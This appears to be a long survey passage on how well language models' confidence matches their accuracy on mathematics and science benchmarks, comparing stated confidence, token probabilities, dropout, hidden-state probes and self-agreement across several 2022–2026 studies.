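Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced the approach in 2022 by training GPT-3 to state calibrated confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that, for models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 that stated confidence was still often too high, possibly because models imitate how people express certainty.

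### Before and after solving

A user might want to know whether a model can solve a problem before paying for a long attempt. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested how much less reliable a model's stated confidence is before an attempt than after it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 first estimated their chance of solving each problem, under instructions not to attempt it. They then solved it and rated their answer with both the problem and the answer in view. The mathematical part had 500 problems from RealMath, which its creators took from the website Mathematics Stack Exchange.

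| Model | When asked | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Before solving | 0.381 | 0.366 | 0.719 |
| GPT-5.4 | After solving | 0.315 | 0.330 | 0.751 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Before solving | 0.188 | 0.231 | 0.500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | After solving | 0.108 | 0.140 | 0.791 |

Before solving, Claude's confidence did not distinguish the problems it would get right from the ones it would get wrong. After solving, its confidence distinguished them fairly well, and the improvement is much larger than the margins of error of about 0.09 either way. GPT-5.4's estimates improved only slightly, and the margins of error before and after solving overlap.

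GPT-5.4's stated confidence after solving is poorly calibrated. Its Brier score of 0.330 is worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% every time. But its confidence values rank correct answers above incorrect ones about as well as Claude's do, so mapping those values to observed accuracy would make them much more useful.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that confidence estimates were more accurate after answering, and that they improved most on mathematics. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after answering. The first number estimates the chance that the model can solve the problem, and the second the chance that its particular answer is right. On logic puzzles, however, Claude's calibration was worse after solving, with ECE rising from 0.34 to 0.47.

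### Competition problems

Zeng and colleagues ran eight models five times each on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. Three were ordinary chat models, two were trained on long solutions written by a stronger reasoning model, and three were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. None of this training aimed to improve calibration.

The last column below is accuracy plus ECE, which is the highest average confidence consistent with the other figures. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equaled this maximum.

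| Model | Type | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Average confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 11% | 0.76 | 0.67 | 87% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Learned from solutions | 47% | 0.34 | 0.85 | 81% |
| DeepCoder-14B | Reinforcement learning | 58% | 0.22 | 0.87 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 10% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Learned from solutions | 66% | 0.24 | 0.81 | 90% |
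| Skywork-32B | Reinforcement learning | 51% | 0.18 | 0.93 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 23% | 0.57 | 0.80 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 68% | 0.14 | 0.94 | 82% |

The reasoning models appear far better calibrated than the chat models, mostly because they are more accurate. Qwen2.5-32B's average confidence was probably about 85%, but it got only 10% of its answers right. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B appears to have been at least as confident on average, but its ECE was much lower because it got 66% right. Skywork-32B, which was built from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is an exception. It was less accurate than that model, but it was also less confident and had a lower ECE.

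Higher accuracy alone does not explain the improvement in AUROC. All eight models' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better on AIME than on GPQA Diamond or on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPQA's multiple-choice format may explain part of its gap with AIME, since a model with low confidence can still guess the right option. Each model's 300 answers come from only 60 problems, so small differences in AUROC mean little.

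### Hard questions and easy ones

If a model's confidence changes less than its accuracy between tests, the model will tend to be overconfident on hard tests and may be underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* compared stated confidence with accuracy in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using a preregistered plan. Across six question sets, the models' average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic questions from the law school admission test, where they got 59% right, and underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

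None of the six sets tests mathematics, but one, LifeEval, varies the difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. Each question gives a person's sex and current minimum age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability comes from US life tables. On average, the models gave 34% for the one-year range, compared with a true figure of 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, compared with 92%.

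The study also measured how much overconfidence grew as the questions became harder. A score of 0 means that confidence fully follows difficulty, and 1 means that it does not respond at all. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the six chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence barely changed with difficulty.

Random error in a model's stated confidence is enough to produce a hard-easy effect, in which average confidence is too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high. If a model has a rough sense of its chances of being right but reports it with random error, its stated confidence will follow its accuracy only partly. The effect is therefore not evidence of a motive or a specific flaw, in models or in people.

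Overconfidence on hard mathematics problems is easy to find in small models. *DirEAG* (Xu, Zhu and Gao, 2026) asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for answers and confidence on GSM8K and on GSM-Hard, a version with larger numbers. Accuracy was 34 to 41 points lower on GSM-Hard. If the models were overconfident on both sets, as the size of their expected calibration error (ECE) suggests, their average confidence fell by less than three points, from 97–99% to 95–97%.

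These models were overconfident even on the easier set, but stronger models can be underconfident. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence was below its accuracy in all four question categories, including mathematics.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Three studies of reasoning length measured different things, and their findings appear to contradict each other. Mei and colleagues conclude that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more. Zeng and colleagues found lower confidence with longer reasoning, and *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found less overconfidence.

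Mei and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini the same questions with small, medium and large amounts of reasoning. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% between the lowest and highest settings, and ECE fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, accuracy hardly improved and ECE rose by more than it fell on GPQA. More reasoning also made the models more confident in their wrong answers. Averaged over all the question sets, though, both accuracy and calibration improved, so extra reasoning worsened calibration mainly where it did not produce more right answers.

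GPT-5's results in *ConfidenceBench* were similarly mixed. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. These scores cover the whole benchmark, and only a quarter of its questions are mathematical.

Zeng and colleagues instead let each model decide how long to reason and compared results across different questions. On two sets of science questions, accuracy and confidence were lower when the reasoning was longer. Length may not have caused either drop, since models write more when a question is hard. ECE stayed roughly stable up to about 10,000 tokens, then rose somewhat in the smaller models.

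*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* used tasks with several correct solutions and compared each model's confidence with the share of them it found. With short reasoning, expected calibration error (ECE) was above 78% for every model family, because the models stopped after a few solutions but were still confident. Long reasoning reduced ECE to below 10% for closed models, but it stayed above 56% for open ones.

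A user can therefore treat reduced confidence in an unusually long solution as a warning. Raising the reasoning setting, by contrast, often leads to more correct answers on mathematical problems within a model's reach, so calibration would probably improve, as it did on GPQA. On problems beyond its reach, the model is more likely to become more confident in an answer that is still wrong, as happened on SimpleQA. None of these experiments on length used a mathematics benchmark, so both expectations are extrapolations.

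### Proofs with missing steps

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked models for their confidence in a chain of reasoning instead of a final answer. Each of the 200 problems gives a list of equations and a proof that uses them to rewrite one expression as another, but an average of 12 consecutive steps are missing. The model must fill the gap, citing at most two equations per step, and a program checks every step. The model may instead declare that no valid steps exist, which is correct for only seven problems.

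The model also rates its confidence from 1 to 5. Arkoudas and Batzoglou convert the ratings to probabilities of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. Of 24 models, only three had an ECE below 0.2:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if it had always answered 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% | 0.13 | 0.54 |

The three models have similar calibration scores, but Gemini would have earned about the same score by giving the top rating every time. When it gave a 5, its accuracy differed from the nominal 95% by 12 percentage points, so those answers were right about 83% of the time, hardly more often than its answers overall. For Claude the difference was 5 points, so its top-rated answers were right at least 90% of the time, and a user could have relied on them even though Claude solved only 41% of the problems.

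Some weaker models were confident that a problem had no solution because they had not found one. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each wrongly declared more than 150 gaps impossible to fill, with a median confidence of 4. They often explained this by citing the complexity of the problem or a lack of time, which are reasons for low confidence in the verdict. A mathematician who asks a model whether a conjecture has a counterexample could be misled in the same way.

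### Trusting an answer more as one's own

A model's confidence also depends on whose answer it appears to be rating. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a question with a possible answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The same answer, word for word, appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation in one condition and in the user's turn in the other.

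The main experiment used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and presented each of the four options both in the model's turn, as its "own" answer, and as an answer from the user. Most of the "own" answers were therefore ones the model would not have chosen. The model was still more confident in "own" answers than in the user's, by 18 percentage points on average when it gave a percentage and by 27 when it chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". Only one option is correct, so the probabilities for the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to an average of between 198% and 315% for "own" answers and between 135% and 243% for the user's.

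Another test used GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. The average difference was 10 points for percentages and 14 for phrases, but it varied greatly between models. With percentages, it was 30 points for the smaller Llama 3.1 model and less than one point for Qwen3-30B. The experiment included only one newer closed model, GPT-5.2, which was tested on MMLU. The differences there were 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases.

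Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend showing a model its own answer as if the user had written it, which lowered ECE in nearly all their comparisons. Their results don't establish that this helps identify wrong answers. Confidence fell for both right and wrong answers, and a uniform reduction improves an overconfident model's calibration without changing how its answers rank by confidence.

Mei and colleagues tried a stronger form of separation, giving the reasoning to a fresh session to check for flaws. In their tests, which included no mathematical questions, this improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

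### Round numbers and missing replies

Models tend to state their confidence using a few round values. In the LifeEval test, 91% of the numbers from chat models and 61% of those from reasoning models were multiples of 5%, and four chat models gave only multiples of 5%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou at first asked for any number between 0 and 1, but switched to their five ratings because models kept using the same few values. Mei and colleagues often saw confidence above 85% on wrong answers.

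Rounding stated confidence to the nearest 5% does little harm in itself, but confidence becomes less useful when most answers receive the same number. Suppose a model gives 95% to 70 of its 80 correct answers and to 10 of its 20 incorrect ones, and 80% to all the others. Its AUROC is 0.69. A user who keeps only the answers at 95% has 80 left, of which 87.5% are correct. If she needs 95% accuracy, no threshold will achieve it, because those 80 answers all have the same stated confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence clusters on a few values shared by correct and incorrect answers, even after training aimed at calibration.

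Not all strong models cluster their confidence scores. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of scores, and its accuracy rose with its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly every answer a confidence score of either about 25% or at least 80%.

Some replies contain no usable number, and how researchers treat them can affect the results. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* dropped them, along with 54 replies such as "maybe", and then kept only the questions that every model had answered properly. This left 86 of the 230 questions in the law school set, where overconfidence was a particular problem. If the models failed to reply properly mostly on the hardest questions, the remaining questions would make the models look better than they are.

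*ConfidenceBench* keeps replies that the program can't read and scores each as a random guess with 25% confidence, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. This can still favour a model that fails to answer. If a model is right 40% of the time on some hard questions and always gives 90% confidence, its expected Brier score on them is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49. Unreadable replies would get it a better (lower) score of 0.1875.

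### Combining several statements

A single confidence score from a small model may not be very informative, but a user can ask for it several times in different ways. In the DirEAG method, Xu and colleagues give a model each problem with five different prompts, ranging from ones that urge caution to ones that urge confidence. Each reply contains an answer $a_\ell$ and a confidence $q_\ell$.

The method first corrects each confidence for the prompt that produced it:

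$$\tilde q_\ell = \sigma\big(b_\ell + s \log\tfrac{q_\ell}{1-q_\ell}\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $b_\ell$ shifts the numbers from prompt $\ell$ up or down, and $s$ stretches or compresses them all. The method then adds up the support for each of the $k$ different answers, and for the possibility $\varnothing$ that none of them is right:

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\eta}{k+1} + \sum_{\ell:\, a_\ell = a} w_\ell\, \tilde q_\ell, \qquad \alpha(\varnothing) = \frac{\eta}{k+1} + \beta_0 + \gamma \sum_{\ell} w_\ell\,(1-\tilde q_\ell)$$

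The weights $w_\ell$ represent how reliable each prompt is, and $\eta$, $\beta_0$ and $\gamma$ set the starting support and the effect of low confidence. All these values come from fitting the method to problems with known answers.

Suppose four prompts lead to the answer 12, each with a corrected confidence of 0.8, and one leads to 15 with 0.5. With all weights and $\gamma$ equal to 1, $\beta_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.3$, the support is 0.1 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.3 for 12, 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 for 15 and 0.1 + 4 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.4 for neither. The share for 12 is 3.3 / 5.3 = 0.62. The last step replaces this share with the fraction of answers with similar shares that were right.

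Xu and colleagues tested DirEAG on GSM8K, GSM-Hard and SVAMP, another set of elementary word problems, using three models on each. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, confidence from a single neutral prompt had an ECE of 0.14 to 0.77 and an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.71. DirEAG had an ECE of 0.02 to 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86.

Little of this improvement comes from the stated numbers. Xu and colleagues also ran a version that ignores these numbers, counts how often each answer appears among the five replies, and applies the same final relabelling. This version had a lower ECE than the full method in four of the nine combinations and a higher AUROC in three. The full method's largest advantage in AUROC was 0.04, for Google's Gemma 2 on GSM-Hard. For these models, most of the information came from how often an answer was repeated. Xu and colleagues did not test frontier models,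 which they expected to make too few errors on such problems.

### Where the number comes from

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a stated confidence is just more generated text, and that a model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. *ConfidenceBench* warns that stated confidence may partly reflect the wording of the prompt or how the model tends to follow instructions. The own-answer effect supports this, since the stated confidence changed while the question and answer stayed the same.

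But a habit of speech could not produce DeepSeek-R1's AUROC of 0.94 on AIME. Something available to the model when it states its confidence must be related to whether its answer is right. This could be something superficial, since hard problems often look hard and a solution full of false starts is less likely to be correct. Another reader of the same text might lower their confidence for the same reasons. In Kale's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got no useful signal from the look of the problem alone, and the improvement came once it had an answer to look at. That improvement doesn't require the model to have any access to its own computation. Testing for such access would require showing the same solutions to a different model of similar ability and checking whether its ratings are worse.

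*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* trained linear probes on several open models. These probes are simple formulas that predict whether an answer is correct from a network's internal activations. The best ones outperformed the models' own stated confidence, so the activations contain information about correctness that the stated confidence does not reflect.

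## Tests that infer confidence from token probabilities and repeated answers

Users can estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities. If they can't see those, they can run the problem several times and count how often the same answer comes back. Neither estimate depends on how the model puts its confidence into words, but both still tend to be too high on hard problems.

### The answer tokens and the whole solution

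In August 2026 Ma and colleagues published a comparison of several token-probability signals on three sets of school word problems: GSM8K, SVAMP and the harder GSM-Hard. They tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of four signals for two of these models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. "Answer tokens" and "whole solution" are plain averages of token probabilities.

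| Model | Test set | Accuracy | Answer tokens | Whole solution | P(True) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 82% | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVAMP | 83% | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM-Hard | 35% | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 96% | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B | SVAMP | 97% | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
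| Qwen3-8B | GSM-Hard | 81% | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.183 | 0.028 |

For Qwen3-8B, the ECE of the answer tokens equals the error rate on all three sets. This means the model gave every final answer a probability of almost 100%, whether it was right or wrong. By the time it wrote the answer, it was only copying the conclusion of its working.

An average over the whole solution includes the tokens where the mistake happened. On GSM8K, the running average of Llama's token probabilities started out the same in right and wrong solutions, which tend to open with similar phrases. It then rose in solutions that ended in a right answer and fell in the others. The difference at each token is small but accumulates over the solution. The whole-solution average had a lower ECE than the answer-token average in all 15 combinations of model and test set. On GSM-Hard, the geometric mean had an even lower ECE (0.320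 against 0.457 for Llama), because a single improbable token lowers it more than it lowers the arithmetic mean.

Llama's low ECE on GSM8K (0.053) came mostly from its accuracy happening to be close to its average confidence, which changed little between GSM8K and GSM-Hard. The ECE implies that average confidence on GSM8K was at most 88%. If confidence was too high in every bin on GSM-Hard, it averaged about 81% there, so it fell by at most seven points while accuracy fell by 47.

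Some of the measured overconfidence also comes from how answers were marked. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored only 65% on GSM8K. Ma and colleagues think this is mainly because their program looked for the answer after a marker the model had not learned to use. Correct answers that the program missed were counted as confident errors.

### Asking again and disturbing the network

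P(True), in which a model is asked whether its own answer is true, gave mixed results. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, it cut the ECE on GSM-Hard from 0.725 for the answer tokens to 0.251. For the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the ECE barely changed (0.637 against 0.634). Ma and colleagues also tried a version that adds the true-or-false question straight after the solution to avoid processing the whole text again. It reduced the extra processing by 88% on average, and its ECE was as good or better in 10 of the 15 combinations.

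Dropout works differently. Developers often switch off random parts of a network during training to make it more robust, and one can do the same afterwards to see how stable a prediction is. Ma and colleagues kept the written solution fixed, ran the network over it several times with different parts switched off, and compared the probabilities $P_t$ for each answer token across the $T$ passes. With $H$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and $\bar P$ for the average of the $T$ distributions, the disagreement between passes is

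$$D = H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(P_t)$$

and the confidence is $1 - D$, cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose half the passes put all their probability on 12 and the other half on 15. The averaged distribution has an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), each single pass has an entropy of zero, and the confidence is 0.31. About five passes gave a stable value.

Dropout had the lowest ECE of all the signals on GSM-Hard for all five models, but it benefited from tuning. For each model and test set, Ma and colleagues used 100 problems with known answers to choose what share of the network to switch off, and the result depends heavily on that share. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, increasing the share from 10% to 15% raised the ECE on those 100 problems from 0.16 to 0.51.

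Despite its low ECE, the method also gives little information about individual answers. On GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B's Brier score with dropout was 0.252. Assigning every answer 35% confidence, the model's accuracy, would have scored 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.228, which is better. For Qwen3-8B, the dropout score was 0.148, and a constant 81% would have scored 0.154, which is slightly worse.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

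With a batch of solved problems, a user can replace each raw confidence with the accuracy that usually goes with it. Isotonic regression does this with a step function that may never decrease, so a higher raw value never gets a lower corrected one. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters,

$$\tilde c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\ell + b)}}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

and a simpler relative, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by one fitted number before turning them into probabilities.

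Isotonic regression reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the answer tokens to between 0.003 and 0.077 in all 15 combinations. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Hard, ECE fell from 0.622 to 0.064. Fifty solved problems were often enough. Harder problem sets needed fewer, since a random sample of easy problems contains few errors to learn from.

But correction cannot add information the signal lacks. For Qwen3-4B on GSM-Hard, isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.298 to 0.077, but the resulting Brier score of 0.217 was slightly worse than the 0.210 from giving every answer a confidence of 70%, the model's accuracy. The corrected confidences were about right on average but hardly separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

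Corrections also travel badly. Ma and colleagues fitted them on one model and test set and applied them unchanged to another. With isotonic regression on the answer tokens, the ECE for Llama-3.1-8B changed as follows:

| Correction fitted on | Applied to Llama on | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.056 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 |
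| Llama, GSM8K | GSM-Hard | 0.622 | 0.413 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM-Hard | GSM-Hard | 0.622 | 0.095 |

If a model's confidence is corrected using hard problems, it becomes underconfident on easy ones. A correction fitted on easy problems reduces overconfidence on hard ones, but most of it remains. A mathematician working on an open problem would usually have to rely on a correction fitted on easier problems, because those are usually the ones with known answers.

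### Reading correctness from hidden states

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used the activations from which a model computes its token probabilities to predict whether its answers were right. Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again. The researchers split the working at such words and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extract the intermediate answer from each piece and mark it right or wrong. They then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the mark from the activations at the end of the piece. In many cases a simple linear formula did as well as a network with a hidden layer.

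On new problems from the dataset it was trained on, the probe was fairly well calibrated. Across six open reasoning models, its ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.05 on GSM8K, 0.03 to 0.13 on MATH, and 0.08 to 0.14 on AIME. Its AUROC on AIME was above 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Stopping the reasoning once the probe rated an intermediate answer as likely correct reduced token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy, so the models had often kept reasoning after reaching the right answer.

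Moving the probe to harder problems damaged its calibration far more than its ranking. The figures below are for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, always tested on AIME:

| Probe trained on | AUROC on AIME | ECE on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| GSM8K | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.81 | 0.31 |

The probe trained on logic puzzles ranked AIME answers as well as the one trained on AIME, but its confidence estimates were off by 31 points on average.

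A newer probe, described by Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, seems to transfer better. It pools activations over the whole working instead of reading a single position. They trained it on 3,999 MATH problems and tested it on 580 solutions to problems from AIME and the easier AMC contests. For Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.89 and an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.75 and 0.27 for a baseline that did not use the activations. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether the apparent improvement comes from the pooling, the easier AMC problems or the larger training set.

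Predicting whether a model will answer a mathematics problem correctly appears to require letting it work through the problem first. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on activations recorded after a model had read the question but before it wrote anything. The probes predicted success on a range of knowledge questions but did poorly on mathematical reasoning. This fits Kale's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence did not predict correctness until the model had solved the problem. Users of closed models also can't use probes, because probes need access to a model's internals.

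### Self-agreement and the early results

In a 2023 paper, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced a way to make models more accurate by sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. Different lines of reasoning can reach the same right answer, whereas mistakes are more likely to lead to different answers. Other researchers soon began to use the share of solutions that gave the most common answer as a confidence score.

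*Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested three confidence scores based on repeated answers, with 16 samples per problem. Suppose ten of the answers are 12, four are 15 and two are 7. The first score, ordinary self-agreement, is the share of the most common answer, 10/16 = 0.63. The second counts the different answers and gives 1 − 3/16 = 0.81. The third calculates the most common answer's share of the votes against each rival separately and multiplies the shares, (10/14) × (10/12) = 0.60, so it is more sensitive to a close second place.

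On GSM8K with Mistral-7B, an early open model, self-agreement had an ECE of 0.148 and a Brier score of 0.185. The average token probability over the whole solution did worse, at 0.394 and 0.399, and the average over the answer tokens alone did worse still, at 0.505 and 0.488. P(True) came closest to self-agreement, with a slightly lower ECE of 0.127 but a higher Brier score of 0.267. Wang, Song and colleagues attribute its good ECE scores to answers clustering in one or two bins. Self-agreement worked about as well with eight samples as with 16 or more.

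These were weak models on easy problems, but *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also finds that self-agreement tracks correctness in reasoning models, across 36 combinations of model and dataset. Its method needs no answer key and only one extra sample per problem. It checks whether that sample matches the first answer and pools the results over many problems with similar confidence scores. The share of matches is an unbiased estimate of average self-agreement at that score. The method therefore estimates how often the model would repeat its answer, which the paper notes is not the probability that the answer is right.

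### Ding's audit of self-agreement

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, an audit that Kaihua Ding published in July 2026, examines how much those two can differ. The data came from 53 people in a graduate computer science course, whom Ding calls runners. Each runner used their own prompts and compared two conditions on the same questions. They compared either GPT-4.1 nano with the larger GPT-4.1 mini, mini answering directly with mini instructed to reason step by step, or mini with the full GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME exams going back to 1983. The runners each drew 50 samples per question under each condition, and together they drew 265,000.

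Ding scored each majority answer as right or wrong and measured the rank correlation between correctness and self-agreement. Zero means no association, and higher values mean that right answers tend to come with more agreement.

| Condition | GPQA: self-agreement | GPQA: majority right | GPQA: correlation | GPQA: ECE | AIME: self-agreement | AIME: majority right | AIME: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
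| Nano | 76% | 40% | 0.21 | 0.36 | 39% | 23% | 0.47 |
| Mini (compared with nano) | 83% | 51% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 51% | 32% | 0.59 |
| Mini, direct answer | 80% | 52% | 0.26 | 0.30 | 58% | 36% | 0.55 |
| Mini, step by step | 79% | 58% | 0.38 | 0.22 | 61% | 44% | 0.58 |
| Mini (compared with GPT-4.1) | 82% | 52% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 46% | 24% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 46% | 17% | 0.31 |

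All twelve correlations are positive and stay positive after resampling either the runners or the questions. They are higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38), as expected, because chance matches are much rarer among AIME's integer answers.

On GPQA, GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than any other model and was the worst calibrated. At least 80% of its samples matched in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On AIME, GPT-4.1 agreed with itself no more than mini did on the same problems, but it was right less often and its correlation was again lower.

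The model versions used in the original comparison had not been recorded, so Ding repeated part of it with fixed versions, one prompt and 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1's repeated answers again agreed more than mini's (89% against 82%), and both models answered 48% of the questions correctly. The differences in ECE and correlation were in the same direction as before but were too small to be statistically significant with so few questions.

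GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and the main audit includes no reasoning models. Asking mini to reason step by step raised the accuracy of its individual samples by about seven points on both tests and gave it the best ECE on GPQA, but barely changed the correlation on AIME. Training for long reasoning might improve calibration by a similar amount or more. Ding suggests that post-training can concentrate a model's probability on one answer faster than it makes that answer more likely to be correct. The experiments on reinforcement learning examine this effect more directly.

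Self-agreement also did not clearly predict correctness better than the other measures. On 50 GPQA questions with mini, its correlation with correctness was 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the margins of error were far wider than these differences. On 50 AIME problems, all three measures were weak predictors, and the program could read a stated confidence in only three of the replies.

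Even a weak signal can save money. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a clear majority has formed. It used 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50, with the same error rate. But sending low-agreement questions to GPT-4.1 gave at most 36% accuracy, compared with 40% from using mini for everything.

### Agreement on a letter, and on the same mistake

On a multiple-choice test, 50 identical answers may reflect a tendency to choose a certain letter. Ding took 48 GPQA questions, shuffled the options in two random ways, and drew 50 samples for each order. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, although with 48 questions the margins of error overlap. Mini's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Some of the agreement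 on GPQA therefore came from the position of the options rather than their content. AIME answers are integers, with no options to choose from, which is one more reason to give the AIME results more weight when assessing mathematics.

Ding then tested three models from another company, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, on 48 GPQA questions, sampling ten answers per question from each model. Opus, the largest, had the highest self-agreement, averaging 94%. It got 58% of the questions right and Sonnet 63%, a difference of two or three questions. When at least 80% of the samples matched, Opus was wrong 36% of the time and Sonnet 20%. The correlation between self-agreement and correctness was also weaker for Opus, at 0.44 against 0.74 for Sonnet. These models reason internally even when asked for a direct answer, so the pattern is not limited to models like GPT-4.1. However, the sample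 is small, and Ding calls the check exploratory.

The same data show that models from different companies can share a high-agreement mistake. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet both missed 14 of the 46 questions they had in common, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those. Their general letter preferences would predict about five matches. GPT-4.1 and Haiku chose the same wrong option on ten of the 15 questions they both missed. GPT-4.1 and Opus did so on six of 12, which is not statistically significant. All four models missed the same six questions, and a few of the GPQA answer keys may be wrong. Measuring how much a second model adds to repeated samples from one requires controlled comparisons of panels.

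### Why the samples agree on a wrong answer

Fifty samples can agree on a wrong answer because the model tends to give that answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time, about 35 of 50 independent samples will contain it. Agreement might be even higher if something about a particular run pushes all the samples towards one answer. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Ding's data to measure how much of the agreement each explanation accounts for.

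They took every set of 50 samples whose majority was wrong and looked at the *other* sets for the same question, mostly from other runners. Those gave an estimate of how often the model is right on that question and how it spreads its wrong answers. From these frequencies they simulated independent samples, kept the simulated sets whose majority was wrong, and compared the average agreement in the simulation with the real one:

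$$\phi = \frac{\text{average agreement in simulated wrong majorities}}{\text{average agreement in real wrong majorities}}$$

If real wrong majorities averaged 60% agreement and simulated ones averaged 45%, $\phi$ would be 0.75, meaning that a stable preference would account for three quarters of the agreement.

$\phi$ was between 0.81 and 0.93 on GPQA and between 0.59 and 0.78 on AIME. When the simulation spread wrong answers evenly, it reproduced only 34% to 55% of the agreement across both tests, so the models' preferences for particular wrong answers matter.

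Differences between the runners' prompts could explain the missing agreement on AIME more simply than a hidden dependence between the samples. If one prompt leads a model to 84 and another leads it to 210, samples within each run agree strongly, but it is hard to predict from the other runs which answer they will agree on. Ding had noticed that when samples agreed strongly on a wrong answer on AIME, that answer often differed between runners. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues let the preference for particular answers vary from run to run, their simulation produced more agreement on AIME than the real data showed, so this kind of variation is enough to account for the missing agreement.

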